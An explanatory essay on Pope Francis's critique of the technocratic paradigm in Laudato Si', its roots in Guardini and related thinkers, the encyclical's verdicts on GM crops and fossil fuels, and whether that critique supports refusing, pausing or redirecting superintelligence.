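# Laudato Si's critique of the technocratic paradigm and the case for refusing superintelligence

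## The documents, their authority, and what refusing superintelligence would mean

*Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis's June 2015 letter on the environment, criticises what he called the technocratic paradigm, the habit of letting efficiency, control and profit alone decide what counts as true, good and worth doing. Francis later applied this criticism to artificial intelligence (AI), as did his successor, Leo XIV. Some people who accept the criticism argue that humanity must therefore refuse superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Others accept it just as fully but conclude only that people must change what AI is for, who owns it and who oversees it.

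### Four documents, 2015 to 2026

Francis (2015) addressed *Laudato Si’* to "every person living on this planet". He followed the example of John XXIII, who wrote a letter on peace to all people of good will, Catholic or not, when nuclear war seemed near. Francis begins with the evidence on pollution and climate, moves on to principles from the Jewish and Christian tradition, and then examines the causes of the damage, where he discusses the technocratic paradigm. He then makes proposals for politics and personal life. The letter is not about AI, and Francis meant it as an addition to the Church's Social Doctrine, the body of Catholic teaching on society, economy and politics that began with Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* in 1891.

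Eight years later, Francis judged the world's response too weak, and on 4 October 2023 he published *Laudate Deum* ("Praise God"), a much shorter text on the climate crisis. Vatican News' *Laudate Deum* (2023) reports that he thought the world was close to breaking point and considered it beyond doubt that humans cause global warming. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, in its notice *Laudate Deum*, said the text was meant for all people of goodwill. Francis ended by warning that human beings who claim God's place become their own worst enemies, which applies well beyond the climate.

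In January 2025 the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI. Dicasteries are departments of the Roman Curia, the central administration that helps the pope govern the Church (Laudato Si' Action Platform, *Theological Glossary*, 2026). Francis approved the note on 14 January, and it is dated 28 January. The heads of the two departments wanted to help parents, teachers, pastors and bishops think about AI, and hoped to reach readers outside the Church too. The note first distinguishes intelligence in a machine from intelligence in a person, then offers guidelines for developing and using AI. Among the dangers it lists is that AI might promote the technocratic paradigm, and it uses that term.

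Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum* (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026), and the Vatican published it on 25 May. In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he recalled that Leo XIII had seen industry uproot factory workers and their families and had decided that the Church could not keep its distance. Leo XIV thought AI was a change of similar size, perhaps with greater consequences. He said that he had listened to engineers, politicians, parents and teachers and had come to believe that AI must be "disarmed", by which he meant freed from competition for dominance and from monopoly control, but not rejected. He claimed no engineering expertise, saying "We do not possess technical answers". Catholic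 News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* reports that the speakers beside him included Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who said that ambition, competition and money influence developers like himself and asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

### How much authority each document has

Catholics owe these four texts different degrees of deference, and an argument for a ban can have no more authority than the text it relies on. The term "magisterium" means both the teaching authority of the pope and bishops and the teaching they give.

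*Laudato Si'* and *Magnifica Humanitas* are encyclicals, major teaching letters of a pope. According to Church Life Journal's *A Very Short Guide to Understanding the Scope, Purpose, and Doctrinal Weight*, encyclicals belong to the pope's ordinary teaching authority and carry significant doctrinal weight. *Laudate Deum* is an apostolic exhortation, a genre in which a pope urges people to act. Exhortations have moral and pastoral authority but do not define dogma or make law. *Antiqua et Nova* is a note, which the two departments wrote and signed and the pope approved. Church Life Journal's guide has no separate entry for notes. The closest entry is the instruction, which a department issues with the pope's approval to explain how Catholics should apply a more authoritative text.

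The Catholic broadcaster EWTN ranks papal encyclicals above exhortations, and both above addresses such as Leo's speech at the launch. Rank alone does not settle how firmly a pope means something. EWTN cites *Lumen Gentium*, the Second Vatican Council's constitution on the Church, which lists three signs: the character of the document, how often the pope repeats the doctrine, and his manner of speaking. Two popes have now taught the criticism of the technocratic paradigm, so by the test of repetition it carries much more weight than a remark about one kind of machine in one paragraph of a departmental note.

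Authority also varies inside a single document. The theologian Richard Gaillardetz (2017) attributed this to a change in encyclicals, which were fairly concise condemnations of error in the early and middle nineteenth century and became long works of theology from Leo XIII onwards. A reader therefore has to separate binding doctrine from the reflection around it, which Catholics may find valuable without having to assent to it. His example is *Mulieris Dignitatem*, in which John Paul II repeated the Church's doctrine against ordaining women and supported it with a non-doctrinal theory of how the sexes complement each other. Gaillardetz also did not dismiss a pope's interviews, which rank below formal teaching, because the pope gives them as pope and not as a private theologian. A cardinal's or bishop's personal view of AI has less authority than such an interview.

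### Moral principles and prudential judgments

A moral principle is a rule about what people owe one another, or God, in all circumstances. A prudential judgment applies such a principle to particular facts, and Catholics may reasonably disagree about it because they may interpret the facts differently.

A single paragraph of *Laudato Si'* contains both a principle and an empirical claim. The principle is that the climate is a common good that belongs to everyone. The empirical claim, which Francis based on scientific studies, is that greenhouse gases from human activity caused most of the recent warming, though volcanoes, the earth's orbit and the solar cycle also play a part. Someone could dispute his reading of the studies and still fully accept the principle. A policy on emissions depends on both, so it is a prudential judgment.

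The Church admits that its teachers can go wrong at this level. In *Donum Veritatis* (1990), an instruction on the work of theologians, the Vatican's Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith conceded that some documents of the magisterium "might not be free from all deficiencies", since bishops and their advisers have not always seen every side of a question. Word on Fire, a Catholic media ministry, quotes the passage and comments that pointing out such a fault does not amount to denying the Church's authority. It also holds that Catholics should generally be disposed to accept what the magisterium teaches. A Catholic who dissents from a prudential teaching therefore still needs a reason, and a better reading of the facts can be one.

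It is hard to say whether refusing superintelligence is a matter of principle or a prudential judgment, and *Antiqua et Nova* offers support for either view. In a passage on war and self-destruction, it calls for a clear stand against all applications of technology that "inherently threaten human life and dignity". A few paragraphs later, it calls for people to evaluate individual applications of AI in particular contexts, and warns that they cannot always predict the effects at the outset. If superintelligence inherently threatens life and dignity, then refusing it is a matter of principle and no engineering result could make it acceptable. If the threat comes from how companies are likely to build it, or from the fact that nobody yet knows how to control it, then refusing it is a prudential judgment. That judgment might still be right, but it would depend on forecasts about control, rivalry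 between companies, and whether governments could enforce a ban. A Catholic could accept every principle in the four documents and still dispute those forecasts.

Francis once applied a principle to a whole class of machine. The two dicasteries recall that he asked for a prohibition on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, which find and strike targets without direct human intervention, arguing that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. On this argument, using such a weapon is wrong even when it works exactly as its makers intended. Anyone who wants to rule out superintelligence on principle likewise has to find a wrong in it that would remain if the system worked perfectly.

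### AGI, superintelligence and the systems of 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical single system able to perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. It could meet that definition without being better than a competent person at anything, whereas a superintelligence would be better than people at essentially every cognitive task. The two dicasteries make roughly this distinction early in their note, where they report the view that AGI might one day reach superintelligence. Near the end they blur it by describing AGI as AI that would "match or surpass" human intelligence. They treat both as hypothetical.

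Both definitions concern only performance. The two dicasteries hold that AI can carry out tasks in sophisticated ways but cannot think, and that even an AGI which seemed truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature". One can agree with them and still worry about superintelligence, or still want it. A system with no inner life could outperform people at research, persuasion or military planning, with much the same consequences as if it had one.

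In January 2025 the note described current AI as "narrow" systems, typically limited to functions such as translating languages or classifying images. That description no longer fits frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of a given time. By late 2026 a single such system can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. People disagree about whether the best of these systems already amount to AGI, partly because they define it differently. None outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so superintelligence remains hypothetical. Developers also do not fully understand the systems they already have. Catholic News Service reported that at the launch in May 2026, Olah called some aspects of advanced AI "mysterious, even unsettling" and said that researchers keep finding behaviours in their models that they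 cannot fully explain.

### Four answers to superintelligence

"Refusing" superintelligence can mean several things, and one decision shows how they differ. Suppose a company is about to start a training run, which uses thousands of chips, often for months, to turn data into a model. The company's researchers think the model may outperform people at almost any intellectual work.

Permanent renunciation is a decision never to build superintelligence, whatever safety research achieves. A company that made this decision would cancel a training run meant to produce superintelligence, and would still refuse if its safety team proved ten years later that people could control the model. The company could go on training other models, so someone would have to draw the line between a very capable system and a superintelligent one before a run, when nobody knows exactly how capable the result will be.

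A conditional prohibition also leaves the chips idle, so a visitor to the company that day could not tell which of the two policies it was following. The policies differ in what would reopen the matter. Under a conditional prohibition, the responsible authority may lift the ban once developers meet stated conditions, such as strong evidence that people can control the system and broad public consent. The company has to prove that it has met the conditions, and somebody outside the company has to judge whether it has. If the conditions turn out to be impossible to meet, the ban becomes permanent by default.

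A pause is a stop or slowdown for a limited time, meant to let safeguards and public decision-making catch up. For example, the company might postpone its run by a year. When the year is over, it may start the run even if nobody has shown the system to be safe, which a conditional prohibition would not allow.

Redirection means continuing to develop a technology while changing its aims, design, ownership and oversight, so the company's training run can go ahead in some form. The company might train its model for medical research instead of replacing office staff, admit outside inspectors, or share control with public bodies and the people whose lives the model will affect. But if the company's only reason for the run is to get ahead of a rival, redirection may well require dropping it. Redirection does not require everyone to give up superintelligence as such.

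The answers also need different premises. Permanent renunciation needs a claim that holds at all times, either that superintelligence is wrong in itself or that nobody could ever make it safe. A conditional prohibition, a pause, or redirection can rest on a prudential judgment about present conditions.

The choice among them depends on whether a critique of a mentality can forbid an artefact. It seems that it cannot, because the technocratic paradigm is a way of judging, and people can abandon a way of judging and keep the machines they built under its influence. The two dicasteries write that AI, like any product of human creativity, can serve good or bad ends. Yet they also deny that technology is neutral, and they think that its products reflect the worldview of the people who develop, own, use and regulate them. If an artefact can reflect a mentality in this way, then some artefact might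 reflect it so fully that nobody who gave up the mentality would have a reason to build the thing. Leo XIV's remarks at the launch are compatible with either refusing superintelligence or redirecting it. He compared the disarming of AI to nuclear disarmament, which aims to do away with a class of weapon, but he also said that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone, which assumes that people go on using it. Those who would refuse superintelligence and those who would redirect it disagree about whether it is more like nuclear weapons or nuclear energy.

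## What Laudato Si' means by the technocratic paradigm

Whether criticism of the technocratic paradigm can count against building superintelligence depends on what the paradigm is. In chapter three of *Laudato Si'*, Francis writes that a certain way of understanding human life and activity "has gone awry", and he calls it the "dominant technocratic paradigm" (paragraph 101). St. Anne Barrington's *Human Roots of the Ecological Crisis*, a parish guide to the chapter, takes its summary from this passage. A paradigm in this sense is a pattern of thought that people apply to one case after another, usually without noticing that they could think differently.

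Francis begins with thanks for technology. In paragraph 102 he quotes John Paul II's description of science and technology as "wonderful products of a God-given human creativity", and in paragraph 103 he admires aircraft and skyscrapers. In paragraph 104 he starts to worry about who holds the power. Francis thinks that nuclear energy, biotechnology, information technology and the knowledge of DNA have given dominance over everyone else to the people who understand them and, above all, have the money to use them. In paragraph 105 he rejects the belief that every increase in power is progress, "as if reality, goodness and truth automatically flow from technological and economic power". In *A Growing Technocratic Paradigm*, a section of *Laudate Deum* (2023), he wrote that "deep down" the paradigm consists in this belief. At its simplest, then, the paradigm is the mistaken inference that because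 people can do more, they know more of what is true and good.

### The parts of the concept

Francis describes the technocratic paradigm most fully in paragraph 106. A person, whom he calls the subject, uses logical and rational procedures to gain control over an external object, and treats it as "something formless, completely open to manipulation". Francis accepts that people act on nature, as they always have. He thinks that for a long time they took what things offered and respected what those things allowed, but that now they try to extract everything they can and often forget the reality in front of them. A farmer who chooses crops to suit his soil works in the older way. If he comes to regard the soil only as something that holds plants upright while fertiliser feeds them, he has moved to the newer way, which may give him larger harvests for years.

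Someone who sees a thing as formless material will not see that its nature limits what people can do to it without ruining it, so the assumption of unlimited growth follows easily. Francis says that the idea of infinite growth attracts economists, financiers and experts in technology, and that it rests on a lie. He names three false beliefs behind it: that energy and resources are infinite, that people can renew them quickly, and that the earth can easily absorb the harm. These beliefs are about the physical world, so we can check them directly against evidence, unlike some of the chapter's other claims.

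In paragraph 107, Francis argues that people turn the method and aims of science and technology into an "epistemological paradigm", a standard for what counts as knowledge, and apply it to individuals and whole societies. Questions that the method handles badly, such as what a job is for or whether a town is a good place to grow old in, start to look like matters of taste. Francis sees damage to the environment as only one sign of this reduction.

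In the same paragraph, Francis claims that technology is not neutral but carries the priorities of those who design, finance and use it. Technical products create a framework that conditions how people live, and powerful groups shape that framework to suit their interests. The Distributist Review's *Laudato Si' and the Critique of the Technocratic Paradigm* illustrates this with North American highways and car parks. Once planners have built a suburb around the car, residents cannot realistically walk to work, although nobody has forbidden it. Francis concludes that decisions which look purely technical are decisions about the kind of society people want.

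In paragraph 114 of Laudato Si', Francis repeats that science and technology are not neutral, explaining that various intentions and possibilities are in play from the beginning of a process to the end and can take distinct shapes. This claim is weaker than it may sound, since even a wheelchair ramp reflects its designer's judgment that disabled people belong in the building. It implies that designers could have made a technology differently, which supports redirecting the technology, but the case for refusing it must also show that no acceptable shape is available.

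Paragraph 108 is bleaker. Francis writes that it is now "inconceivable" to promote a different culture and use technology as a mere instrument, because people can hardly do without its resources and find it even harder to use them without submitting to their internal logic. On its own, this passage would imply that redirecting technology is hopeless. Yet in paragraph 112 he writes, "We have the freedom needed to limit and direct technology", and gives examples, such as cooperatives of small producers who adopt less polluting methods and choose a less consumerist life. The two paragraphs are consistent if 108 describes what usually happens and 112 describes what people can achieve when they resist. Francis writes "limit" as well as "direct", but he does not say how far the limiting may go.

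In paragraph 109 Francis applies the same analysis to economics and politics. Businesses adopt every technical advance that promises a profit, without concern for the harm it may do to people, and finance overwhelms the real economy. Some circles maintain that technology and market growth will end hunger and repair the environment. Francis thinks hardly anyone now dares to defend this theory, and he is more concerned with conduct. People support the theory by their deeds when they show no interest in a better distribution of wealth or in the rights of future generations. A company can therefore act on the paradigm while its directors sincerely deny believing in it, so a critic who accuses it of doing so needs evidence of what the company does.

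Fragmented knowledge, which Francis discusses in paragraph 110, makes the habit harder to notice. Specialists get results by concentrating on a small part of a problem, but they can lose sight of how the parts connect, and then the wider picture comes to seem irrelevant. Francis wants science to take philosophy and social ethics into account. He adds in paragraph 111 that looking for a separate technical remedy for each environmental problem hides the deeper problems, and that even the best ecological projects can end up following the same logic.

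From paragraph 115, Francis traces the technocratic paradigm to a "modern anthropocentrism" in which human beings put themselves at the centre of reality and value everything else by its use to them. He argues in paragraphs 122 and 123 that this harms human beings too, because people who give absolute priority to their immediate convenience find reasons to use one another. His examples include forced labour, the abandonment of the elderly and the trade in organs. He also warns there that political efforts and the force of law will not be enough while the culture itself is corrupt, because people will see the laws as arbitrary obstacles. The warning would apply to a treaty against superintelligence as well as to a law on pollution, since a ban would not remove people's motives for evading it.

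### Guardini on power and the technical age

Francis took much of this from Romano Guardini (1885–1968), a Catholic priest and philosopher in Germany. Gascoigne, in *Pope Francis’ Critique of the ‘Technocratic Paradigm’*, counts eight citations of Guardini's *The End of the Modern World* (1950) in *Laudato Si'*. According to Catholic News Agency's *The one theologian you need to know about when reading Laudato Si'*, the American priest Robert Barron saw Guardini's influence "on practically every page".

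Paragraph 105 centres on Guardini's claim that "contemporary man has not been trained to use power well". Francis attributes this to immense technological development without a matching development in human responsibility, values and conscience. He also takes from Guardini the observation that people treat power as if it involved no choice. They say that usefulness or security requires a step, and so nobody has to answer for taking it. Gascoigne quotes Guardini as saying that man has power over things but not yet "power over his own power".

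In *Power and Responsibility* (1951), Guardini argued that human beings resemble God partly in their capacity for power and cannot be fully human without exercising it. He did not think power was evil, but he believed people hold it on loan, "in fief", and must answer to God for what they do with it. He hoped for a new kind of person who would rule his own powers as a regent does, on someone else's behalf.

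Guardini had come to terms with the technical age long before, in his *Letters from Lake Como*, written in the 1920s. He had seen a factory, a "great box", break the outline of a small Italian town and felt that a whole way of life was dying there, as it already had in the north. In *Man and Technique*, an extract from the ninth letter, he first asks whether fully human life and work are still possible. He answers that they are not by the old idea of humanity, and that people can soften the process but not stop it. But he thinks the new forces are destructive because nobody has yet mastered them, and the people who could do so "are not yet on the scene". He also denies that Christians can treat technology as something foreign to them. In his view, the ancients would have feared hubris, and only people whom Christian faith had assured of eternal life had the confidence for so dangerous an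 undertaking. He therefore accepts the age and writes that "what we need is not less technology but more", which he immediately corrects to "stronger, more considered, more human technology".

This supports redirection, but less fully than the famous line suggests. Guardini said yes to a historical period, which a person can do without accepting every machine the period produces. He lists standards of what is permissible and impermissible, and a sense of limits, among the things the new humanity must acquire. His claim that nobody can stop the process is a prediction about history, so an opponent of superintelligence can reject it without rejecting his ethics. By 1950, after the atomic bomb, he was also writing that human existence was approaching "an absolute decision" that carried the most extreme danger. Francis leaves the call for more technology out of chapter three, and in paragraph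 114 he says "we do need to slow down".

### Technology, technocracy, enframing and technique

Technology and the technocratic paradigm can each exist without much of the other. M. Anthony Mills points out in *Is Pope Francis Anti-Modern?* (The New Atlantis, 2015) that the Romans deforested large parts of the Mediterranean long before modern science. Conversely, a hospital can own the most advanced scanners available and use them only when they help a patient.

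Technocracy ordinarily means rule by experts, and a society can have it without the technocratic paradigm. Engineers might decide how to build a flood barrier after the residents have decided what it should protect and what they are willing to lose. The paradigm can also flourish without experts in charge, for instance when voters choose whatever policy promises the most growth. The word "technocratic" causes confusion because critics of *Laudato Si'* use it in the political sense. The blog post *R.R. Reno on the strengths and weaknesses of Laudato Si* (2015) quotes an article in which Reno, the editor of the American religious magazine *First Things*, complained of a "technocratic elite" that global capitalism requires and that now dominates political debate. Francis worries about such elites too, especially in paragraph 104, but replacing them would not satisfy him if their successors judged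 everything by efficiency and profit.

Martin Heidegger's "enframing" is much closer to Francis's paradigm. *Tolkien and the Technocratic Paradigm* (2016) traces Francis's diagnosis to Heidegger as well as to Guardini. In "The Question Concerning Technology", Heidegger argued that the essence of technology is a way in which things appear to people, rather than anything technological. In the modern period, things appear as a stock of energy and material on call, which he named "standing-reserve". The Rhine becomes a supplier of water power, and even as scenery it is on call for the tourist industry. Eventually people regard themselves as standing-reserve too. Suroso (2021), in *Teknologi dan Dominasi atas Alam*, treats enframing and Francis's paradigm as the same thing, and what Francis says in paragraph 106 about formless material does sound like Heidegger. But Heidegger and Francis differ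 over causes and remedies. Heidegger thought that nobody chose enframing and that nobody can simply decide to end it, though he hoped art would help. Francis blames particular interests, believes people are free to limit what they build, and thinks that things deserve respect because God made them.

Some Catholic readers take Francis to be more fatalistic than that. Hanby (2015), in *The Gospel of Creation and the Technocratic Paradigm*, reads the paradigm both as a view of what things are and as a kind of fate. He argues that in modern science people know things by controlling them, so what is technically possible becomes the measure of truth. But people can discover the limits of the possible only by crossing the present ones, so refusing to do something they could do looks to them like refusing reason. His example is the smartphone. Twenty years earlier nobody knew they wanted one, and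 then everyone had to reorganise social life around it before they had time to think. Hanby still believes that people can act freely within this fate, but he has less confidence than Francis that law can govern it. His doubts apply to a legal ban on a technology as much as to regulation that would redirect it.

The French sociologist and Protestant theologian Jacques Ellul used "technique" for something wider than the technocratic paradigm. In *The Technological Society* (1954), it means all the methods people have arrived at by reason to achieve the greatest efficiency, in every field from manufacturing to propaganda. A hospital's procedure for sorting emergency patients is technique in this sense, but it belongs to the technocratic paradigm only if the staff let efficiency decide what good care is. *Philosophical and Theological Contributions by Romano Guardini and Jacques Ellul* (Singbo,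 2020) compares the two men's theology of technological power. Its key terms include Guardini's "power over power" and Ellul's "nonpower", which means choosing not to do what one is able to do. Nonpower is closer to permanent renunciation than anything in Guardini. However, Francis cites Guardini and not Ellul, so anyone who bases a case for renouncing superintelligence on nonpower is adding to *Laudato Si'* and cannot claim its authority for that step.

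### Two test cases

Suppose a hospital buys software that assigns patients to operating theatres so that the theatres stand empty as little as possible. Surgeons treat more people and waiting lists shorten, which is the kind of practical help Francis praises in paragraph 112. The problem begins when managers judge each ward by its theatre occupancy. A frail patient who needs an hour of explanation before she can agree to surgery now counts as a delay, and nurses learn to cut that hour short. The managers have come to define good care as high occupancy and to treat the patient as material for the schedule. They can correct this without giving up the software, for example by letting nurses override it and by asking patients afterwards how the staff treated them. The software is not neutral, since its designers included a field for the length of an operation but none for the patient's fear,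 though they can change that too.

Another example is a social media feed that ranks posts by how long each is likely to keep a given user looking at the screen, so that the company can sell that time to advertisers. The paradigm is part of this product's purpose from the start. The company treats its users' attention much as the farmer treated his soil, as something to extract, and it has no reason to stop at any particular number of minutes. Engineers who improve the feed by the company's measure may make users' lives worse. Overrides and surveys would do little, because the fault lies in the goal the company sets for the ranking. The company could give the same software another aim, such as showing people what they later say they were glad to have read, but it would then be selling a different product and probably earning less.

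The concept therefore gives grounds for objecting to a use of the hospital software and to the objective of the feed, but not to the code itself in either case. To extend it to a ban on some machine, a critic would have to find one whose makers could not build it without the objectionable aim.

### Is the concept too broad?

A critic can reply that I have chosen easy examples, and that Francis himself uses the idea much more loosely.

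In chapter three, Francis connects the paradigm with pollution, financial crisis, anxiety, drab apartment blocks and loss of purpose, and places human trafficking in the same culture. In *Techno-Science, Integral Thought, and the Reality of Limits in Laudato Si’*, Sideris (2018) describes the paradigm as "totalizing". If one habit of mind lies behind so many evils, and also behind vaccines and bridges, then we can't decide whether to build a technology by tracing it to that habit.

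The technocratic paradigm is best broken into parts that people can check separately. William O'Neill, in *Re-enchanting the World*, criticises it for giving first place to instrumental causality (what produces what), reducing prudence to technique, and fragmenting ethics as a result. *Laudato Si, The Abolition of Man and Plato’s Republic* gives two essential features: people reduce a creation that demands respect to value-free "nature", and they develop techniques to transform it, including human nature, as the dominant class desires. A reader can ask of a particular project whether its planners see any value in what they are changing apart from its usefulness, who decides what the change is for, and whether the people it affects can say no. A vaccination programme can pass this test, but a feed designed to maximise attention fails it.

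This makes the concept defensible as a way of examining reasons and aims, but it doesn't support the larger historical claim that a single mentality produced most of the modern world's troubles, which Francis asserts more than he demonstrates. It also doesn't justify a prohibition without further premises. Someone who opposes superintelligence because it is "technocratic" still has to say which feature makes it so and why its builders could not remove that feature.

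### The charge of anti-modernism

Reno made the best-known attack on the chapter in First Things' *The Return of Catholic Anti-Modernism*, where he called *Laudato Si'* perhaps the most anti-modern encyclical since the *Syllabus of Errors*, Pius IX's 1864 list of condemned modern opinions. He could cite strong passages, such as paragraph 106, where Francis describes the scientific and experimental method as "already a technique of possession, mastery and transformation", and paragraph 108, where he writes of technology's "ironclad logic". Reno found no hint that a scientist might simply contemplate nature. He also suspected a contradiction, because Francis distrusts the scientific method but relies on climate science and calls for one plan for the whole world, which scientists and technocrats would have to draw up and run. Reno argued that if global warming is as dangerous as Francis believes,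 people will need the modern West's science, wealth and political institutions to deal with it, so a pope should not be denouncing them.

Mills answers by separating modernity from modernism. Modernity is a period of history, with its experimental science, market economies and constitutional governments. Modernism, for Mills, is a family of philosophies about that period. Francis rejects one of them, the view associated with Francis Bacon (1561–1626) that science exists to conquer nature and that nature is raw material. Mills supports the distinction by arguing that technical mastery and scientific understanding have often been separate. Medieval Europeans harnessed water power on a large scale in the twelfth century. Bacon himself urged natural philosophers to imitate craftsmen, because the crafts were advancing and philosophy was not. Engineers still use technologies that grew out of James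 Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, although physicists have dropped the invisible ether that the theory assumed. Mills concludes that a person can reject the ambition to master everything and still value science.

This reading refutes the charge that Francis opposes science or technology as such, and the thanks he gives in paragraphs 102 and 103 support it. It fits paragraph 106 less well. Francis wrote that the experimental method is a technique of mastery "in itself", whereas Mills reads him as criticising only people who turn the method into a complete worldview. Hanby takes the words at face value and argues that experimenters seek control because of how experiments work, even when they mean well. On Hanby's reading, Reno described that sentence accurately and was wrong only to object to it. The rest of the chapter favours Mills, since Francis would hardly thank engineers for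 work he considered corrupt from the start. But Mills's examples also count against Francis. If the Romans stripped whole regions of trees, then premodern people did not live "in tune with" nature as reliably as Francis suggests in paragraph 106. The paradigm then looks like an old temptation that modern power has made far more dangerous, and Francis's critique can survive that correction.

Mills's reply does not answer one of Reno's complaints. Reno faulted Francis in First Things for not laying down a natural-law framework for the proper development of technology, meaning moral rules that anyone could reach by reason and use to tell good development from bad. Mills finds a moral philosophy for modern problems in the encyclical, but a moral philosophy is not a procedure for deciding them. Francis gives examples in paragraph 112 when he describes the paradigm, but no rule for choosing among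 technologies. He comes closer to giving one later in the chapter, when he discusses genetically modified crops.

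## How Laudato Si' judges particular technologies

Francis judges several technologies in *Laudato Si'*, and his verdicts range from gratitude to condemnation. He never compares these verdicts or explains how they fit together, so readers have to infer any rule behind them. They are still better evidence of what his critique forbids than his general remarks, because in each case he had to weigh the technology's benefits against its harms.

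### Technology that heals and connects

In paragraph 102, Francis writes that technology has "remedied countless evils", and he gives thanks especially for progress in medicine, engineering and communications. In paragraph 131, he compares scientists and engineers to artists and argues that nobody should prevent them from using their God-given talents to serve others.

Francis writes in paragraph 103 that technology improves life "when well directed", and his comments on digital media show what he means. In paragraph 47 he grants that these media let people share knowledge and affection, but he complains that they can also shield people from one another's pain and joy, and let them drop a relationship on a whim. He asks for efforts to make these media a source of culture, and does not ask anyone to give them up.

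### Genetically modified crops

Scientists make a genetically modified (GM) crop by altering a plant's genes directly, for example so that it survives a weedkiller. Francis discusses these crops in paragraphs 130 to 135. He first says that people may intervene in plants and animals when human life requires it, but he quotes the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, against making animals suffer or die needlessly. Francis also cites John Paul II, who valued genetics for its uses in farming and industry but warned against "indiscriminate genetic manipulation".

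Francis also borrows a test from John Paul II, who held that a legitimate intervention helps nature to develop "in its own line", as God intended. The test is hard to use. Maize altered to survive drought seems to pass, since it is still maize and grows better. Maize that scientists have made sterile so that farmers must buy new seed seems to fail. A plant that produces a human medicine could pass or fail. Francis does not apply the test to any crop, and looks at the facts instead.

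Laudato Si' acknowledges several points in favour of genetic modification. Genes mutate in nature, and farmers have long domesticated and crossed species. Scientists developed GM cereals after observing bacteria that alter plant genomes naturally. Francis finds no conclusive proof that GM cereals harm people, and he accepts that in some regions they have brought economic growth that helped solve problems.

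But he also notes that modern techniques work faster than natural change, and that in many places productive land became concentrated among a few owners after the crops arrived. Small producers had to give up farming. The most vulnerable became temporary labourers, and many rural workers moved to poor parts of the cities. He thinks the spread of these crops also destroys networks of ecosystems and reduces the variety of what a region grows. A handful of companies come to control the seed and other supplies, and sterile seeds would make farmers more dependent on them.

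Almost all of these objections concern who owns the land and the seed, and how large the farms are, rather than the altered genes. In paragraph 129 Francis makes much the same complaint about large-scale agriculture without mentioning GM crops, since economies of scale force smallholders to sell. A defender of the crops could therefore reply that he blames the seed for the effects of the market. His evidence is also thin, since he cites a 2005 document from a commission of the Argentine bishops for the loss of small producers and nothing for the damage to ecosystems. The defender's reply has limits, though, because a company can design a seed that pays off mainly on large farms, and such a seed adds to the market pressure on neighbouring smallholders. Whelan (2024), in a report for the Laudato Si' Research Institute in Oxford, treats the encyclical as a challenge to industrialised agriculture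 as a whole and as a reason to consider agroecology, or farming that fits local ecosystems. If that is right, a ban on modified seed alone would leave most of Francis's concerns unaddressed.

In paragraph 135 he names the people who should take part in the debate: farmers, consumers, civil authorities, scientists, seed producers and "people living near fumigated fields". People in the last group breathe whatever farmers spray on the crop, though they may neither grow it nor profit from it. He includes seed producers even though he has just criticised their power over the market. He wants all the participants to have adequate and reliable information, because interested parties sometimes disclose only what suits them. He mentions ideological as well as commercial interests, so the warning applies to campaigners against GM crops as much as to the companies. He also asks for more money for independent,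 interdisciplinary research.

Francis gives no general verdict on genetic modification because, he says, it varies so much, involving plants or animals and serving medical or agricultural purposes. The risks do not always come from the technique, and may come from improper or excessive use of it. He also limits the Church's role, writing that it has no reason to offer a definitive opinion on many concrete questions (paragraph 61) and does not presume to settle scientific questions or to replace politics (paragraph 188). Since he finds nothing wrong in the mere act of altering a plant's genes, his judgment has to depend on the effects, which differ by crop and place.

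Journalists drew opposite conclusions from the passage. IPS's *Pope Francis Joins Battle Against Transgenic Crops* (2015) reported that he condemned genetically modified organisms, which paragraph 133 contradicts. Agri-Pulse's *Pope Francis gives measured thumbs up for biotechnology* correctly reported that he wanted people to judge each case separately, and added that they should look at the end result and not the process. This addition fairly describes his attitude to laboratory methods, but he cares a great deal about the process by which people decide whether to plant the crop.

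Judging case by case can also end in refusal. In paragraph 185 Francis lists questions to ask about any proposed venture, such as what it will accomplish, for whom, at what risk, and who will pay the costs. In paragraph 187 he accepts that people may decide not to proceed. A government could ban one GM crop in one region on these grounds without contradicting what he writes about GM crops in general.

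### Fossil fuels

Francis is much firmer about fossil fuels. In paragraph 165 he writes that technology based on them "needs to be progressively replaced without delay", and he names coal first, then oil and, to a lesser degree, gas. Until renewable energy is more widely accessible, he accepts that people may choose the less harmful alternative or look for short-term solutions. A clinic that runs a diesel generator because the electricity supply keeps failing presumably does nothing wrong. In paragraph 180 he allows transitional technologies, as long as binding commitments are gradually adopted alongside them. Without such commitments, a government could call any new gas plant transitional and run it for fifty years.

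This verdict covers a whole class of technology, unlike his judgment on GM crops. Francis accepts the scientific consensus on global warming, so he regards the harm as established. The harm also comes from ordinary use. A coal-fired power station emits carbon dioxide even when honest people own it and run it well, so a change of owner would not solve the problem. People can also get electricity in other ways, although Francis admits in paragraph 26 that most of the world had minimal access to clean energy and that engineers still had to develop adequate storage. He seems to think that an alternative need only be good enough for people to begin the change.

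In paragraph 170 he also quotes the bishops of Bolivia, who hold that countries that grew rich by emitting greenhouse gases have a greater responsibility for solving the problem, and in paragraph 172 he asks for technology and money for poorer countries. Without this help, a phase-out would shift the cost to people who did little to cause the damage.

By 2023 Francis had become less patient. In *Laudate Deum* he complained that "the abandonment of fossil fuels" was not happening fast enough. He pointed to the protection of the ozone layer as proof that countries can achieve a great deal when they have the will. Governments had agreed to phase out chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, while people continued to use refrigerators.

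### Slowing down and accepting less growth

Francis also writes about the pace and volume of human activity as a whole. In paragraph 114 he says nobody is suggesting "a return to the Stone Age", but he asks people to slow down and look at reality differently. They should keep the sustainable progress they have made and recover the values and goals that their "delusions of grandeur" swept away. He does not say how long they should go slowly or which technologies should wait. A society could do what he asks by taking more time over its decisions, or by halting a project while it thinks, without giving up any technology for good.

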